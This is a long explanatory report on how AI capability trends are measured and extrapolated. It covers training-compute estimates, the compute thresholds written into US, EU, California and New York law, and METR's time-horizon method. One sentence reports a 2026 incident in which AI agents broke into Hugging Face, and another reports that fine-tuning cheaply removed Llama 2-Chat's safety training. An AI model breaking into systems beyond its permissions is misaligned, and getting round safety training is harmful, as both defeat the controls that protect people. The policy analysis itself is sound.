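# Capability Trend Measurements in AI Policymaking

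## What a capability trend is and how it is projected forward

A capability trend is a series of measurements, taken across successive AI models or years, that shows how fast some aspect of AI is changing. The best-known series track the computing power that companies use to train their models and the length of the software tasks that AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own, using tools) can finish. Researchers plot the measurements against time, fit a line and often extend it into future years. Both the measurements and the lines now appear in testimony to legislators, official reports, export rules and the thresholds in AI laws.

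Governments want such series because the evidence they would normally wait for arrives late. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A trend gives some warning before harm occurs. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* promises "hard numbers" in a debate often driven by speculation. Trends also help governments allow for the time it takes to make a law. If the computing power used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year and a law takes two years to draft and pass, the largest models will have used about 25 times as much when it takes effect as when drafting began.

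Four organisations are the main producers:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of AI models and publishes growth rates for computing power, chips, spending and test scores.
- METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI agents and publishes the chart of task lengths that newspapers have compared to Moore's law, the old regularity in the number of transistors on a chip.
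- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested over 30 leading models since November 2023. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that it had until then shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies.
- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, works from expert judgement as well as data. Its four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, appear in the *International AI Safety Report*, which treats all four as plausible.

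### Inputs, test results and effects

The things these organisations track fall into three groups, and a good deal of confusion in policy debates comes from sliding between them.

The main input to a model is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). When a developer doesn't publish this figure, outsiders estimate it. Another input is money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the compute and infrastructure spending of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

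Test results are models' scores on fixed sets of tasks, called benchmarks. One example is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. Another example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Effects are what happens when people use the systems. Most policy is about them, but they are the hardest to measure as a series over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has one example, the 17% of biology preprints that acknowledge help from a language model, but an acknowledgement is weak evidence of whether the biology got better. METR ran a more direct test, a randomised trial with experienced software developers, who worked 19% slower with early-2025 tools but believed AI was speeding them up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds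 that newer models do speed developers up, but also that the trial no longer works, because some developers decline to take part or hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most.

Benchmark scores were rising in early 2025 while the measured effect on these developers was negative. But inputs, scores and effects tend to move together over longer periods, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, sensibly suggests using separate trend lines to check one another. A forecaster has reason to be less sure when the trend lines diverge.

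### Exponential growth and the logarithmic axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (those at or near the highest capability available at their release) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a starting value of 1 becomes 5 after one year, 25 after two and 3,125 after five.

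A quantity that starts at N and grows by a factor of g each year reaches N × gᵗ after t years. Its doubling time is 12 × log 2 ÷ log g months, or 5.2 months when g = 5. Epoch AI also expresses this fivefold annual growth as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

This growth is nearly unreadable on an ordinary axis. If the last of the six values is a metre high, the one before it is 20 centimetres high, the one before that is 4 centimetres, and the first is a third of a millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal multiplication, so growth at a constant rate becomes a straight line whose steepness gives the growth rate. Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, uses such an axis in its chart, with each step up marking a tenfold increase.

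Large errors look small on a logarithmic axis. If the gridlines mark powers of ten, a point that is wrong by a factor of two is off by less than a third of the distance between gridlines.

Not every capability trend is exponential. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly, by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. METR's time horizons grew exponentially over the same period. The two findings are compatible because an index point has no natural size. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index can pool many benchmarks only because it is not tied to an outside scale such as human working time. Whether AI progress looks exponential therefore depends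 partly on the unit of measurement.

### Carrying the line forward

Extrapolation means extending a trend fitted to past data to dates or values not yet observed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, treats it as the baseline for forecasting. The forecaster looks at how a quantity has grown, works out why, and assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious obstacle.

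Extending the trend line is a reasonable place to start, but it assumes that the curve has the right shape, that whatever drove the growth will keep driving it, and that the test tasks will measure the same thing at the end of the line as at the start. The last assumption is hard to meet. Epoch AI examines the causes of growth one by one (investment, data, hardware and energy) and finds no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It says growth could slow if investor sentiment shifts, regulation is tight, or chips or power run short, and could speed up if AI systems take over much of AI research.

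Small differences in starting assumptions change a projection a great deal. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report*, from early 2026, gives roughly 3,000 times in its main text and 125 times in the summary box of the same chapter. Fourfold annual growth for five years yields 1,024, fivefold annual growth for five years yields 3,125, and fivefold annual growth for three years yields 125. All three projections are consistent with much the same trend, but a minister who saw only one of them would get a very different idea of 2030 from a minister who saw another.

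### Four sources of error

It helps to separate the kinds of uncertainty in a projection, which people often treat as one. Each data point has some error, and so does the slope. The trend may also break, and the number on the axis may be a poor stand-in for what the policymaker cares about.

The estimate for a single model can be very uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data under METR's method, ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI noted. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could establish its upper limit. David Rein of METR urged readers on Twitter to take the phrase "extremely noisy" literally.

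The slope of a trend is usually more certain than any single point on it. On a logarithmic axis, an error that multiplies every point by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to include uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. For this reason, Fox's explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises them to watch the slope more than the latest point.

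Measurement errors distort a trend's slope when they differ between old and new models. METR (2026) changed its task set in January, and the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time for the trend since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Unlike an error in the level, an error in the slope grows as the forecast extends. If time horizons are overestimated by a factor of 2.3, a forecast with a 131-day doubling time is off by about five months, however far ahead it looks. But over two years, a 165-day doubling time gives 21-fold growth, while a 131-day doubling time gives 48-fold growth.

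The choice of starting date can matter even more. With METR's newer tasks the doubling time is about 196 days over the whole period from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Training compute is steadier, but the same thing happens. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the fivefold annual growth since 2020, and Epoch AI also finds 4.4-fold growth since 2010 in a wider set of models that includes image recognition. Over five years those rates lead to quite different places:

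| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6.0 months | 1,024× |
| 4.4× | 5.6 months | 1,649× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 3,125× |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 7,776× |

An interval of this kind describes how well a line fits past data, assuming a line is the right fit, and doesn't cover the possibility that the trend will stop holding. Some breaks in a trend are foreseeable. Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculates that runs get about 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI thinks runs beyond a year are unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, and growth over five years would be 580-fold instead of 3,125-fold.

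The shape of the curve is also in dispute. An S-curve looks like an exponential at first, then passes a turning point and levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and finds that the turning point has already passed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects such fits because, with only the early part of the curve to go on, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. Measurements so far favor METR's view. In the month the S-curve paper appeared, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, against roughly 5 for a model only two and a half months older. Still, the S-curve paper mainly argues that exponential forecasts are fragile, which seems right. Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes the same criticism.

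Progress can also outpace a trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the long-run trend implied a time horizon a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She guessed 24 hours to be safe. The 12-hour estimate came in February. She does not take that number literally, but with ten months left in the year, she concluded that her forecast had been much too low.

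Better statistics on the same data will not settle what the number stands for. Training compute and time horizons are proxies, quantities that are easy to measure and are used in place of ones that matter but are hard to measure. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) confuses the two when it carries a seven-month doubling time forward and concludes that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. The doubling time is for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, and 5,000 times that is some 330 hours, or two months of a software engineer's working time, on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, at even odds of success. A system with that time horizon would be remarkable, but "5,000 times more capable" is not an accurate description of it.

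Even within software, equal steps on the axis may not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get barely any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The mismatch is larger outside well-specified tasks. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that when models had to design new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Newer models come closer to that standard than those of a year earlier.

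In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, benchmarks imply task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's models manage on the company's internal work, and 41 times as long for Google's. These multiples are uncertain because he extrapolated the benchmark task lengths from index scores and had little data from Anthropic. METR found a gap in the same direction when it tested models on less tidy tasks.

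## Training compute estimates and the thresholds written into law

Legislators have relied on training compute more than on any other proxy for capability. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or rule applies to a model. Its main advantage is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The drawbacks are that outsiders usually have to estimate a model's training compute, and that the same amount of compute produces a better model every year.

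### Estimating the compute of a single model

One way to estimate training compute starts from the model itself. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it processes text in pieces called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To predict the next token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter for every token of training text:

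training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens in training. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

When a developer keeps the model's size secret, outsiders start from the hardware instead:

training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

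Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, often about a third. OpenAI never published these details for GPT-4, but the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that the company had trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the training compute would total between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

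Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's estimates, says they are expected to be accurate within a factor of two, or a factor of five for recent models with undisclosed details, such as GPT-4. An error of that size can make it unclear whether a model has crossed a legal threshold. If an estimate of 10²⁶ operations could be off by a factor of five, the true figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶.

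Vladimir Nesov estimates training compute from chip specifications and the prices companies charge. In a LessWrong thread that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform*, he described his earlier guess that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for any given token) and trained on 120 tokens per parameter. The formula converts those guesses to roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and he revised the guesses to 450 billion and 60, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵. Both pairs of guesses were reasonable given public information, but the resulting estimates fall on opposite sides of the 10²⁶ threshold.

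He also had to reconsider the precision of the arithmetic. Older Nvidia chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the newer Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. An outsider who knows the chips and the running time but guesses the wrong precision will get the wrong total compute.

Developers know their own training compute totals much better. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let them use either method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

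### The growth series since 2018

The public record of compute growth began in May 2018 with *AI and Compute*, an OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) used a larger sample of 123 models and found much slower growth, with compute doubling about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after. Several of the researchers later founded Epoch AI, which has continued the series. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a growth rate of 4.6 times a year.

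| Source | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest runs since 2012 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Notable models since 2010 | about 6 months | about 4× |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Largest runs | 5.5 months | 4.6× |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

OpenAI's estimated growth rate, a doubling every 3.4 months, was high because the analysis covered only record-setting models and ended with an exceptionally large one, the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero of October 2017. GPT-3 appeared 31 months later with at most about twice AlphaGo Zero's compute. At OpenAI's rate, it would have had more than 500 times as much.

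The estimates since 2022 agree well with one another, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because largely the same people built the database behind all of them. Data centres provide a somewhat separate check. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.4-fold annual increase in the length of training runs gives 4.6-fold annual growth in training compute.

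### How 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ became legal thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order gave no reason for either number. GPT-4 was trained with about a fifth of the higher threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, was trained with half of it. The 10²⁶ threshold therefore covered no existing model but was likely to cover the next generation.

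European Union negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023. The Commission explained that this captured the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Gemini, and that nobody yet understood well enough what models of this size could do. Neither the US nor the EU had run an experiment showing that danger begins at a particular amount of compute. Both chose a round number near GPT-4's training compute, the US above it and the EU below.

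Crossing the EU threshold has heavier consequences. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to provoke bad behaviour), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose this risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as risky or move the threshold.

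In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that used the 10²⁶ threshold. Days earlier, the outgoing administration had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that also used 10²⁶ to decide which models to control. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rules.

States took up the same threshold. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill also set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data). From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute figure. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones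 might be just as dangerous.

The law he signed a year later, SB 53, kept the 10²⁶ compute threshold and replaced the cost test with a revenue test. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million a year, excluding models below the compute threshold, and dropping independent audits that would have been required from 2030. Large developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

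New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the amended version, which defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ figure, on March 27, 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that companies with over $500 million in annual revenue must register, publish a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

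| Rule | Compute threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | Rescission announced May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed, takes effect January 1, 2027 |

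New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the registration deadline. Some press coverage treats the law as already in effect because the state opened its registration portal in November. The state also announced an enforcement team that month, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and approves of their emphasis on transparency because, it argues, the technology changes too fast for more detailed rules.

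### How many models the thresholds catch

Experts disagree about which models are above the threshold today. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the 10²⁶ threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs, but also that five to eight companies fall under the law. The claim about current models looks wrong. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10²⁶ in February 2025, and even GPT-4 was less than one order of magnitude below it.

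A fixed threshold captures more models as training runs grow. With fivefold annual growth, the largest runs gain another factor of ten on the threshold every 17 months. Kumar and Manning forecast the cumulative number of released models above each threshold:

| Threshold | April 2025 | Median for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

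They make this forecast in three steps. They first project the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide this training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when the models in each tenfold size band together received about ten times as much compute as those in the band below. Since each model in the higher band also uses about ten times as much compute, every band contains about the same number of models.

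The count of models above a fixed threshold speeds up because, as the largest run grows, new bands open at the top and the bands already above the threshold stay there. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year in the top band. Growth of 4.1-fold a year moves the top up by about 0.6 of a band, so each year should bring roughly nine more new models above the threshold than the year before.

The 4.1 figure is the least certain part of the forecast. It averages a detailed projection of 3.4-fold growth with a historical rate of 6.3-fold, weighted three to one toward the projection, and Kumar and Manning call that weighting subjective. Their intervals leave out legal questions. The forecast may be too high because the EU doesn't regulate models offered only elsewhere, such as in China, or too low because companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties.

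Epoch AI itself projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and 235 by 2030. If the number grew by the same percentage each year between those two median figures, it would be about 120 at the start of 2029, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their interval.

The 2027 projection is now due, but there is no reliable count to compare it with. Most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so a count for December 2026 depends largely on outside estimates, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that these have been too high. The real number is probably closer to the conservative figure of 10 than it seemed a few months ago. It is hard to tell how much closer, because Epoch AI counts training runs, not releases, and several releases can share one run.

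### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to OpenAI's proposal that companies pace AI development by pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

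*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, even if it put no limit on its own pace. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) use so much of it. Compute therefore still matters a lot for what a company can achieve, but the total for one training run has become a poor guide to how good the resulting model is.

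Because of the word "most", the statement is compatible with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶, as Nesov points out. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its totals include training after pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text), so the figures aren't low because they leave out reinforcement learning.

The disclosure doesn't exempt Anthropic from the state laws. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the threshold, and Chip Dispatch names Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. But some duties apply to individual models. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model, and Anthropic would not have to publish one for a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations.

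Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own misses capable models, IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He gives the example of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and says the incident fell outside the rules for this reason. Since June, Anthropic has asked governments to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks its training is more efficient than theirs. That makes the proposal easier to trust, though Anthropic remains an interested party.

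### Why compute has become a weaker proxy

Training compute used to correlate more closely with a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its law. Larger models trained on more text were reliably better. Developers now also improve models through later reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Some of these methods use a lot of compute that the usual way of counting leaves out.

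Distillation opens the largest gap, because the student model can gain the teacher's abilities without the teacher's compute counting toward its total. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns that use networks of fraudulent accounts to copy a model's abilities at a fraction of the original cost and time. Its main example is the Chinese developer Zhipu, which Anthropic accuses of copying the cybersecurity skills of leading US models. Anthropic sells the models in question, so it has a commercial reason to make this argument. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of the law that also covered models distilled from frontier models at a compute cost above $5 million. The definition that Wiley quotes from the final version uses only the 10²⁶ threshold.

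Fine-tuning is even cheaper. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 on a single chip. The RAISE Act counts some later training towards a model's total compute, but no plausible threshold could detect an addition this small.

Developers can also improve results by increasing the compute a model uses when someone runs it, which training totals don't include. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on its reasoning puzzles in December 2024, the model's score rose from 76% to 88% with about 172 times as much compute per attempt, though its training compute was unchanged.

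Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 took about 10²⁵ by early 2026. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier, and it exempts models that would have seemed alarmingly capable when legislators chose the number.

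### Keeping the threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that the thresholds only need to trigger further scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use them to identify models for notification and further testing, then choose safety measures based on the test results. It also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other metrics.

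This is a good argument, but it depends on which mistakes the filter makes. False alarms are tolerable, since later testing will clear the harmless models. Misses are worse, because a model below the threshold never gets that testing. Kaplan's disclosure is evidence of misses, at least if regulators would want to examine the best Claude models below 10²⁶.

Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but add false alarms. The compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen since 2023, which is a decent argument for the tenfold cut that Anthropic wants. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, that cut would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's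 AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A revenue test like California's would address much of this objection. Anthropic soon agreed to revise the draft, but Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) attributes this to criticism from safety advocates who thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

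A relative threshold would move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They forecast that it would capture a fairly stable 14 to 16 models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Regulators could plan for that workload much more easily. But they would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers keep secret. The rule would also release a model from scrutiny once another training run was more than ten times larger, even if the model were as dangerous as before.

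Capability triggers directly target what regulators care about, but they are awkward in practice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, as models reach the top scores and the test no longer distinguishes them. The paper proposes a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that new tests can replace old ones. Kaplan argues that a developer that wanted to look weaker on a broad capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie, and he thinks auditors could catch the lie. However, a capability trigger comes too late to replace compute as an early warning.

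Developer-based triggers regulate companies rather than individual models. The $500 million revenue tests in California and New York already work partly this way, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape the law for years. A revenue test is easy to check and protects small firms, but it misses a new laboratory that has billions of dollars in funding and nothing yet for sale.

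Counting a company's total compute would fit Kaplan's account better than counting compute per run, since he thinks total compute still matters a great deal. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the compute a company uses to make its models more capable, while exempting some safety research and product work. They would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI progress. Such a rule would be harder to evade by splitting work into smaller runs, but it would require outsiders to sort a company's computing jobs by purpose, which is much more intrusive than adding up the operations in a single training run.

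## Measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete

METR's time horizon is the measure policymakers hear about most among those that directly test what a model can do. METR chose human working time as the unit because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to interpret. A rise from 60% to 80% on a set of coding problems gives a minister little idea of what the model can now do, but most people know roughly what an hour of work is. The unit also puts models from 2019 and 2026 on one scale, even though any task hard enough to challenge the newer model is too hard for the older one.

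### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, an existing METR collection, and seven were eight-hour research problems in machine learning. The other 66 were new tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which METR needed to measure models from before 2023. A program scores every task automatically. The paper gives these examples:

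| Time a person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips |

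METR then timed professionals doing the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimated the times for 21 tasks because it had no usable human times for them.

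Next, METR ran each AI agent about eight times on every task. A run counts as a success if it reaches a score set to match human performance. Longer tasks turned out to be harder for the models too, so METR could fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits β and the time horizon to each agent's record of successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large groups of similar tasks. When a task is as long as the time horizon, the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the chance of success is 50%.

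OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. If its 80% time horizon were five times shorter, as is typical, it would be about 22 minutes and β would be 0.86. The formula then gives o3 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so o3 fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones.

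The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's time horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. The time horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2 in 2019, at two seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes. The fitted line has a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR calculated the interval by randomly resampling its tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time.

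### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, expressed as the time the task would take a person. People often mistake it for how long the AI can work on its own. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. An agent with a 12-hour time horizon might therefore finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in only a few hours. An agent that runs unattended for a week does not necessarily have a one-week time horizon.

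Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" every seven months. METR measured something narrower, a doubling in the length of software tasks AI agents can complete. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

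A 50% time horizon of two hours could mean that the agent reliably completes half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, when its time horizon was a bit over two hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who gives an agent the same two-hour job every day may therefore see it succeed nearly every time or almost never.

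A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's long tasks are meant to be more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who followed the earlier ones.

A task's measured length depends on who is timed, which is perhaps the least noticed issue with these measurements. METR times people who, like new hires or freelancers, have no prior context for the task. When Kwa and colleagues tested the method on real changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take someone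 who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes. The time for someone who knows the project is the relevant one for an employer deciding whether an agent can stand in for an experienced employee.

### Results from 2025 to late 2026

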